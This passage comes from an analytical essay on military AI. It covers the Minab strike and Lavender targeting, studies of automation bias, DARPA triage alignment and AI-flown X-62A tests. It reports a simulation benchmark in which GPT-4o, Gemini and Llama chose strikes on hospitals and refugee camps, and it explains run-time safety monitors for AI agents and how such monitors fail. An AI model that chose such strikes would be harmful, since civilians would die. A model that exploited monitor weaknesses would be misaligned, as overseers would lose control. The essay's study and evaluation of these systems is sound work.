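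A finding of recklessness depends on whether one measures the risk for each target or for the whole list. Suppose each record on a list of 1,000 targets has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the people in charge know this. For any single building, a 1% risk may not seem "substantial". But the chance that every record is right is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, so the commander can be practically certain of hitting something civilian unless someone finds the errors first. A lawyer defending the officer who approved the Minab strike would cite the risk for a single building, but the risk for the whole list seems a better basis for judging the leaders who set the pace of the campaign and cut the staff who might have found the errors.

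American lawyers could also dispute the word "indiscriminate", which usually describes an attack that isn't aimed at a specific military objective. The missiles went where planners sent them, and the planners believed the building was military. On this view, the US broke its duty to verify the target, which makes the state responsible but isn't automatically a war crime. Human Rights Watch argued in March that the strike violated the laws of war and was not a "blameless mistake", even if nobody had deliberately targeted children. That conclusion is easier to defend than the mission's because it doesn't depend on what anyone in the chain of command was thinking.

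The American government has not engaged with either argument in public. Hegseth said in March that the US never targets civilians. Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. After the mission's report, a White House spokesperson dismissed the Human Rights Council's work, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. None of these statements addresses what anyone checked before the missiles were launched.

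### Who answers for the school

The mission's report isn't binding. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case. In practice, any trial would probably have to take place in the United States.

The Minab strike doesn't fit Matthias's responsibility gap, because a person could have discovered the error with a new photograph or a web search. Responsibility is still hard to assign because so many people had a part in the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target database, referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work. Palantir says the data were the government's responsibility, and people familiar with its contracts agree. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note seems to have done more than most.

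Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. That seems right, and it puts the main responsibility on CENTCOM. But he also said that the military had let targeting wither as a career for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Senior officials who neglected the profession and then cut the civilian-harm teams therefore share the blame.

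Nobody can allocate responsibility for the strike fairly without the Pentagon's report. CENTCOM's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered an investigation of his own command, and the Pentagon later moved it to a higher level. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth have told staff they intend to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

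A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. A fixed date would be harder to avoid, since the 30-day rule may not achieve much if the Pentagon can keep calling the investigation unfinished, as it did in October.

### Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises the opposite problem, in which a machine may have made the judgment and people barely checked it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

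According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that about 90% were correct, and then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

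If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants even by the army's own definition. Checking their sex would identify only the women among them. The 10% is also an average, so the error rate may be higher for some people than for others. Suppose 30,000 of those listed had high scores and an error rate of 5%, and the other 7,000 were just above the threshold. For the overall rate to be 10%, about 31% of the second group would have to be mistakes. An officer who approves everyone on the list because he believes the error rate is 10% would be accepting a rate about three times as high for that group.

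Even the identifications counted as correct are doubtful. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included people who worked for Hamas's interior ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the officers who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a militant, the 90% would measure how often the system's output matched their judgments, not how often the people it marked were lawful targets.

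The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. Officers under pressure can break such rules, so the denial doesn't establish what analysts did in practice. But the 20-second and 10% figures come from unnamed sources, and no outsider has been able to test the system.

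Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* also described Lavender as a machine-learning tool that scored how likely a Palestinian was to belong to a militant group. The *New York Times* reported that month that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, close to the limits Abraham's sources had described. Neither finding confirms the error rate or the time officers spent on each name.

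If Abraham's sources are right, the army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and relied on it anyway. CENTCOM apparently had no such figure for Maven. In law, a measured error rate makes it harder for an attacker to plead ignorance. An attacker who knows that one name in ten is wrong has a reason to examine each name, and twenty seconds is not enough time to do that.

Both cases can be explained without a self-learning system. At Minab, the record was not updated when the building changed, and a locked system or a clerk with a card index could have passed on the same outdated record. Lavender's reported errors could all have come from a model that the army trained once and never updated. Learning during use could have made the errors worse in both cases. If Maven had treated each past approval of the Minab site as confirmation, every careless review would have raised its confidence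 in the IRGC label. Similarly, if Lavender had learned from the names that officers approved after 20 seconds, it would have counted nearly every man it marked as a correct identification.

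## Experiments on how people use AI advice in military decisions

Nobody has published a count of how often officers accepted a wrong recommendation at CENTCOM or in Gaza. In an experiment, researchers decide beforehand which advice will be wrong, so they can count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Both kinds of error have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that left three people dead after the Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft and its crews, as was usual, relied on the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the paper describes as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

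### A baseline from nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person had to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

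In most rounds, they then read a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for those with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

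Changing an answer isn't automation bias by itself, because about half the recommendations were right. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes that mattered were corrections, roughly what changing answers blindly would have achieved, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background. But few people had that much background, as three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86.

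The task was also very hard for them. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing between two answers. It may be reasonable for someone who is guessing to take any advice they are given.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 finished the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

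The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice against the visible parts of the aircraft. A participant showed this bias by switching to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched on advice from an "extensively tested" adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
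| Switched on advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

(The switching rates in this table seem to cover only some of the rounds, since Kahn and colleagues elsewhere put overall switching at 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets.)

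The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to either group. The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, while the public hardly did. That is a sensible habit outside the experiment, but it couldn't help the cadets here because an "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as any other.

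The reason the cadets did better is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues suspect their training, including what West Point teaches about AI, but say they can't prove it. Their statistics give some reason to doubt it. The cadets knew far more about AI than the public did, but in the model that included AI background, neither that background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained. The gap may therefore come from something the survey didn't measure, such as the kind of person West Point admits. The public sample had also answered three years earlier, and most of its nine countries were not English-speaking. To find out whether training works, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets and then test the whole group.

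The design also can't separate good judgment from stubbornness. Advice that is right half the time on a question with two answers provides no information, so the best policy in easy rounds is to ignore it. A cadet who stubbornly never changed his mind would also have shown no automation bias.

### Counting people who were already right

Kahn and colleagues expected the cadets to show less algorithm aversion too, but found almost the same rate in both groups. They also concluded that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Neither result seems reliable because of how the researchers counted.

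This study counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it, so people who already agreed with the AI counted as rejecting its advice. Suppose 100 cadets each receive correct advice about an aircraft, and 80 of them had already identified it correctly. Those 80 keep their answer, and half of the other 20 switch. Only ten cadets have turned down a correction, but under the study's definition 90 have rejected the advice.

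The number of rounds suggests that the analysis included rounds in which the AI didn't contradict the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easy rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis covers 516, roughly twice as many as if it had included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Including cadets who had no contrary advice to reject seems to be a bigger problem.

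The same flaw affects the figures for automation bias, but there it probably makes the cadets look worse. Wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right. The cadets probably started with more correct answers, yet they changed fewer of them to wrong ones.

### What changes in combat

About half the advice in these experiments was wrong, and an army is unlikely to buy a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' rate of 8.3% may therefore be too low an estimate for a system that is nearly always right.

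This doesn't make accurate systems more dangerous overall. If an adviser is wrong in 50 cases out of 100 and an officer follows 8% of the wrong advice, she makes four mistakes because of it. If a better adviser is wrong in two cases out of 100 and she follows 60% of the wrong advice, she makes 1.2. But with so few mistakes, she gets little practice in spotting them.

The survey also measured only one form of automation bias, acting on bad advice. Another form is failing to act because a system gave no warning, as staff apparently did with Maven before the Minab strike. The respondents could not make that error, because in rounds without advice they moved on.

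The survey respondents also did not have to fear being killed or killing someone, and it is hard to guess whether fear would make them rely on AI more or less. The Vincennes crew rejected the machine's answer under extreme stress, while the Patriot crews relied on theirs. People in combat also work in teams and under orders. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if commanders write procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the commanders, and testing individual soldiers for bias won't reveal it. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) argues for studying how people in defence adopt AI at the workplaces where they use it. Such studies would show the effect of orders and routines, although researchers would often not know which advice was wrong.

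### Medics and machines that think alike

Every question in the aircraft task had a correct answer, but experts often disagree about the right answer in battlefield triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too few medics. In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, studies whether medics would hand such decisions to an AI that decides as they would. The programme manager, Turek (2024), uses "trust" to mean this willingness to delegate. DARPA (2023) expected the important traits to include how a decision-maker responds to time pressure and what values guide the order of care.

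Researchers first give a medic short scenarios and score the answers on four attributes. "Affiliation focus" is how far the medic favours patients from their own unit, and "merit focus" is how far the medic considers whether patients are to blame for what happened. The other two are concern for one's own safety and a preference for looking for more casualties over staying with the present ones.

They then set an AI to match the same scores. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios made for this purpose, in which each possible decision has a label such as high or low risk aversion. Kitware, one of the contractors, describes its system in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple calculation, rather than the model, picks the option closest to the target score. If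 a medic scores 0.2 on affiliation focus, and the model rates treating a soldier from her unit at 0.9 and treating a stranger at 0.1, the system chooses to treat the stranger.

Finally, the medic reads the decisions of several decision-makers, rates her trust in each, and chooses among them. One has her scores, one is an unadjusted language model, and one is set to differ from her as much as possible.

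McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Medics trusted a decision-maker more if its choices resembled theirs, but the correlation was 0.22 or 0.23, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when they had to choose, they preferred the aligned AI to the unadjusted one 85% of the time, which matches the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. The two results are compatible because someone who trusts one system only slightly more than another can still choose it every time.

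McVay leads the programme's own evaluation team, so an independent repetition would be valuable. British researchers used the same methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. But the analysis was still to come in March 2026, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published that month by Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory.

The British medics learned only after the exercise that an AI had made the decisions. DARPA had planned something similar for the American tests, with a human professional's decisions mixed in, as the programme manager explained in I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. Hiding the source helps isolate the effect of decision style, but the British trial therefore can't show whether medics would still delegate if they knew a machine was deciding, which an army would need to know.

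A medic has some justification for delegating to an AI that shares her priorities if she has thought carefully about them and no answer is clearly better. But this similarity is not evidence that the AI can recognise internal bleeding, and a medic with a bad habit would also prefer an AI that shares it. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which the wounded are treated. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, where that rule may not determine who is treated first. But injuries are seldom exactly equal, and an AI set to favour the medic's own unit could do so even when a patient from outside it is slightly worse off. If the medic approved, as she probably would, the programme would record more trust.

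McVay and colleagues tested the scores outside a questionnaire, in virtual reality, where medics moved freely among casualties. The medics' scores predicted the order in which they treated people and whom they evacuated. The second phase also extends the work to cyber defence and, Kitware says, to delegation with no human in the loop. The medic would then see no individual decision before it took effect, so it would matter much more whether she trusted the AI for its competence or for its resemblance to her.

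### Explanations, confidence scores and delays

There is only weak evidence that people rely on AI more wisely when they can see why it recommends something, as designers often hope. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people explanations of an AI's answers on tasks such as judging reviews and solving logic questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

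A simple calculation shows how this can look like progress. Let $q$ be the share of advice that is right, $a$ the chance that a person accepts right advice, and $b$ the chance that she accepts wrong advice. If there are two possible answers, she is correct with probability

$$qa+(1-q)(1-b).$$

Suppose she accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice without explanations. With explanations, she accepts 90% and 60%, so she is worse at telling right advice from wrong.

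| Share of advice that is right | Her accuracy without explanations | Her accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 60% | 72% | 70% |

If the AI adviser is good, a user's score improves just because she agrees with it more often. A company that tested its explanations only with a good model would report a success, but the same explanations would do harm if the model later got worse. Researchers therefore need to publish $a$ and $b$ separately, and should say that reliance has improved only if the gap between them has grown.

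Confidence scores seem somewhat better. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A likely reason is that people and the model did poorly on the same cases, so a person who distrusted the model had no better answer. A score also helps only if it matches how often the model is right.

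Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

Making people think before they accept advice has worked better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested 199 people on a task about healthy meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received explanations, but they liked the designs less. According to a 2025 review by Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs get users to check an answer independently, while explanations that are too simple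 or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

In the West Point study, every cadet had to identify the aircraft before seeing any advice, which is one of the designs that reduce overreliance. Officers whose software shows a recommended target as soon as they open the file might therefore follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 targets also adds more than eight hours to one officer's work. The delay is useful only if she has something other than the recommendation to examine.

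### When an update moves the errors

Users can learn an AI's weaknesses through experience, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. In the experiments in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that people learned when to accept a model's recommendations and when to overrule it. An update that made the model more accurate could still make the team less accurate if the model began to fail in cases where people had learned to trust it.

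Suppose an analyst called Mara uses software that identifies aircraft in photographs. It gets 10 out of every 100 wrong, always in pictures taken from behind. Mara knows this and identifies those aircraft herself, so she and the software together get all 100 right. An update reduces the software's errors to seven in every 100. Three are still in pictures taken from behind, and Mara corrects them. The other four are aircraft carrying extra fuel tanks, which the old version always recognised, and she misses these errors.

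| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors, pictures from behind | 10 | 3 |
| Software's errors, extra fuel tanks | 0 | 4 |
| Software alone, correct | 90 | 93 |
| Mara and the software, correct | 100 | 96 |

The update doesn't harm everyone. If a user catches a share $c$ of the errors in pictures taken from behind and none of the new ones, she makes $10(1-c)$ mistakes with the old version and $3(1-c)+4$ with the new one. The new version is worse for her if

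$$3(1-c)+4>10(1-c),\qquad\text{that is, if } c>\tfrac{3}{7}\approx 43\%.$$

A beginner who accepts all of the software's advice makes seven mistakes instead of ten, but people who had learned the software's weaknesses well do worse. A test with new recruits would not show this decline.

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility with the previous version as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For Mara's software, that share is 86 out of 90, or 96%. For Fibresolve's update, it was 220 out of 222, or 99%, so doctors who knew the old version had little to relearn. Developers can also train a new model to avoid errors on cases the old one got right, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

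In a follow-up that tested models without human users, Megha Srivastava and colleagues (2020) found that retraining a model could introduce new errors even when the new data was of the same kind, because training involves chance. These errors could also increase while overall accuracy improved. So developers can't assume that a routine retraining is harmless just because nothing important has changed.

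Mara would eventually notice the problem with fuel tanks if someone told her each time she was wrong, but in war she may not find out for months, or ever. Showing her the four pictures would help more than a release note that listed only "accuracy up from 90% to 93%", which might encourage her to check less.

The developer of a retrained system can warn its user before each release, but a self-learning system has no releases to give the developer that chance. If the system changes faster than the user can discover its errors, she will never learn from experience how much to rely on it.

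### Language models in a simulated war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined how bad language models' advice might be, which is a separate question from whether people can recognise bad advice. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated air wars, 30 for each model. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn. Of the 30 available actions, five were strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

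| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About a third | About a sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

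Every model chose to attack civilians in some simulations, which breaches the principle of distinction. With six countries and 14 turns, a simulation could contain up to 252 actions, so even Llama's civilian strikes were less than 2% of the maximum. The strikes were clustered, with about five per affected simulation for each of the three models (the average number of strikes divided by the share of simulations that had any). The models seem to have differed mainly in how often they began attacking civilians, and much less in what they did afterwards. One country's attack may have provoked another's, but the averages can't confirm this.

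The dual-use strikes are harder to judge. They raise legal questions but don't necessarily break the law, since a bridge that carries an army's supplies can be a lawful target. The differences between the models on these strikes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Drinkall also set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East to see whether the models treated regions differently. He found no sign of this for civilian strikes. But Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea, and Llama chose 48% more in Eastern Europe. With only ten simulations per model and region, the study could easily have missed smaller biases.

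Drinkall acknowledges several limits to the scores. Half of the actions on the menu were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged the models to attack. He estimated casualties from just three past attacks for each kind of target, so the figures are useful for comparing models but don't predict deaths. He had no human players, so nobody knows whether officers given the same menu would have done better. The models had no commander who could refuse their suggestions, whereas a decision-support system would.

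Developers have since released newer models, and armed forces may use versions adapted to their needs. The 2025 scores can't replace tests of those systems. If a routine update can introduce new errors into Mara's software, a new language model can also make new errors, even if it scores better on average. An army would have to rerun the benchmark on the exact version it plans to use, ideally alongside officers playing the same scenarios.

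The rise in expected casualties is probably the most useful finding for anyone who relies on such a system. Across the three models, expected casualties per strike rose by about two-thirds between the first four turns and the last five. The models were locked during the simulation, and only the account of the war they read before each turn changed. If an officer had checked the advice closely at the start, found it moderate and then relaxed, his trust would have been well calibrated for the early turns but not for the later ones. Keeping the model locked would not have protected him, so a test of such a system should last at least as long as the operation it is meant for.

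## Learning software in aircraft and the evidence for its safety

Since December 2022 the US Air Force has let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter rebuilt for experiments, with people on board. The flights went well, but most of the evidence that they were safe concerns an older, simpler system that could take control from the agents. The agents changed too often for anyone to collect much evidence about them.

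### From simulated dogfights to real ones

Most of the first flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme. ACE started with dogfighting, or close-range combat, because fighter pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before harder missions. Developers trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent flies a simulated jet, at first more or less at random. It might gain points for getting behind its opponent and lose them for hitting the ground, and the training program makes the manoeuvres that earned points more likely. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent with specialised policies for different parts of a fight and another policy that chose among them. In 2020 a different company's agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights.

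In December 2022, AI agents controlled the X-62A in the air for the first time. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that over 12 flights the agents fought simulated opponents while staying within real airspace boundaries. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences between the live and simulated results. Engineers used the flight data to revise agents and flew them again within hours, and The Washington Times (2024) reports that they retrained agents daily.

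By September 2023 the ACE team had made 21 flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, as Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The X-62A then fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, first defensively, then offensively, and finally nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

Engineers made all these changes on the ground, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an agent learned during flight. The agents were therefore retrained systems, although they changed far more often than a medical device like Fibresolve.

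### What protected the aircraft

The X-62A monitors more than 200 limits. When it gets close to one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The Air Force proved this system in the late 1990s and did not change it when it installed the AI. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots", but he rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than a normal F-16 flight. The tests could be low risk because their safety didn't depend on how good the agents were.

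The safety pilot could also disconnect an agent, but a person may be too slow. If the jets were 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour, the pilot had about 1.1 seconds to act.

Kohler writes that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. But a safety trip works without the pilot touching the switch, and Kohler doesn't say how many trips occurred, so an agent that set one off on every flight could have the same record. Defense News reported in *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) that officials declined to say how often the X-62A won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the purpose was to show that the Air Force could test such agents safely. The flights support that claim, but they don't show that an agent would be safe without the trips.

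Nobody had proved mathematically that the agents would obey the safety rules. The Defense Department said the team had trained and tested them for compliance "in advance of formal verification methods", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

### Flights in 2025 and 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what work on the X-62A had left out, including real sensors, contested environments and opponents who don't cooperate. Later tests have included some of these.

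Throughout 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project on agents that evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, the agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations, which should stop them from depending on the quirks of one simulator. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions, more than 100 test points in the air, and updates that reached the aircraft within hours. The students also gave feedback on algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation.

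In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many attempts, if any, failed or whether the T-38 tried to get away. Parallel tests tried "enhanced safety rules" for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

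By July an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. Taylor (2026) explains in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* that the equipment added to the aircraft leaves its core software unchanged and lets a pilot in the cockpit switch between human and AI control.

### How a run-time monitor works

The safety trips are a run-time monitor, which is a simple, separately verified component that monitors a more complex one in use and takes over when a safety limit is near. The complex component can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. The simple one performs a much easier task, such as levelling off, so engineers can check it thoroughly. A switching rule determines which one controls the aircraft.

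The rule has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose a jet dives at angle $\gamma$ towards a minimum altitude, and the backup pulls up with a load factor of $N$ (the force on the pilot, in multiples of normal weight). If the speed $V$ stays constant, the height lost during the pull-up is

$$\Delta H=\frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{N-\cos\gamma}{N-1}.$$

At 200 metres per second, in a 30-degree dive and with a load factor of 5, the aircraft loses about 134 metres while pulling out. If it needs another second to roll level and begin pulling, it loses 100 metres more, so the backup must take over at least 234 metres above the limit. In a 60-degree dive, the backup would have to take over about 650 metres above the limit.

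The monitor therefore keeps calculating what would happen if the backup took over now. The agent stays in control as long as the backup could still bring the aircraft to level flight above the limit. If the calculation is right and the backup works, the aircraft will stay above the limit however bad the agent is, even if no one can explain what the agent does.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the two sets of commands instead of switching between them:

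$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and $\beta$ determines how early the backup's share of control becomes noticeable. If $\beta$ were 0.02 per metre, an invented value, the backup would have 5% of the control at a margin of 150 metres, half at 35 metres, and all of it at zero.

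In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and load. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits every time, but the load factor went over its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls behaved in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Even this small error matters, because the proof behind Guardrails applies to a simplified jet, a single point flying without wind, and engineers have to add a margin for everything the model leaves out. Slightly exceeding a 4 g limit is harmless in a fighter built for much more, but a similar error could cause a crash when the limit is the ground.

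Guardrails could supervise an AI agent in the same way, though these flights didn't test that. An agent might send commands that no pilot would think of. An independent test would also be useful, since Singletary runs a company that develops such safety systems.

### Where monitors fail

A monitor needs a safe fallback. A train can stop, and a jet with enough height can usually level off. But if a jet is dodging a missile, leveling off to stay within a load limit protects the wings and lets the missile hit. The air force could allow higher limits in combat, but somebody would have to decide in advance which danger is worse.

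The monitor also has to detect whether the system is within its limits. An aircraft can measure its altitude and compare its position with a map of the terrain. A self-driving car's monitor has to see pedestrians, and for that it will probably need machine learning too, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If the car's controller and its monitor share a camera, glare from a low sun can make both miss the same pedestrian.

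Automatic protection can itself cause an accident. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and 346 people died.

### Why the ground is easier than civilians

The rule "do not hit the ground" suits a monitor well because altitude is measurable, the aircraft's motion over the next few seconds is predictable from physics, and climbing is nearly always safe.

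"Do not attack civilians" is much harder to turn into a limit. Whether a man in a field is a civilian, and whether he has lost his protection, depends on who he is and what he is doing, and no instrument measures either. The monitor would need a classifier to judge this, and a learned classifier is the kind of component that monitors are supposed to guard against. Even a perfect classifier couldn't determine whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, because the law sets no numerical limit. Weapons do have the advantage that holding fire is usually a safe fallback, though it is less safe for a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles.

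Engineers can instead monitor stand-ins, such as a boundary, a time limit or a list of protected buildings. The Defense Department's account of ACE similarly lists combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire as "ethical requirements". These are mostly rules about geometry and procedure. That is reasonable for practice fights over a test range, but an agent could satisfy all of them without being able to recognise a civilian.

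Stand-ins also depend on the information they use. A no-strike boundary around the school in Minab would have worked if someone had entered the school in the database.

### What flights without failure prove

Suppose an agent fails on any given flight with probability $p$, and the flights are independent. The chance of $n$ flights without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians reject, at the 95% confidence level, any $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate that survives is

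$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 21 flights this is about 13%, so an agent's 21 perfect flights don't rule out a failure rate of about one flight in eight.

Civil aviation requires far more. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that catastrophic failures must be so rare that none is expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one model, which means a rate of about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take some 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

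Airliners still get certified, because testing is only part of the evidence. Engineers also examine how the software works, and may end up, say, 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults at all. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines this confidence with test results and assumes the worst about anything unknown. In a simplified version, let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would have got through $n$ hours of testing. Once the system has passed, the chance that it also gets through the next $10n$ hours is at least

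$$\min_{0\le x\le1}\frac{0.95+0.05x^{11}}{0.95+0.05x}\approx 96\%.$$

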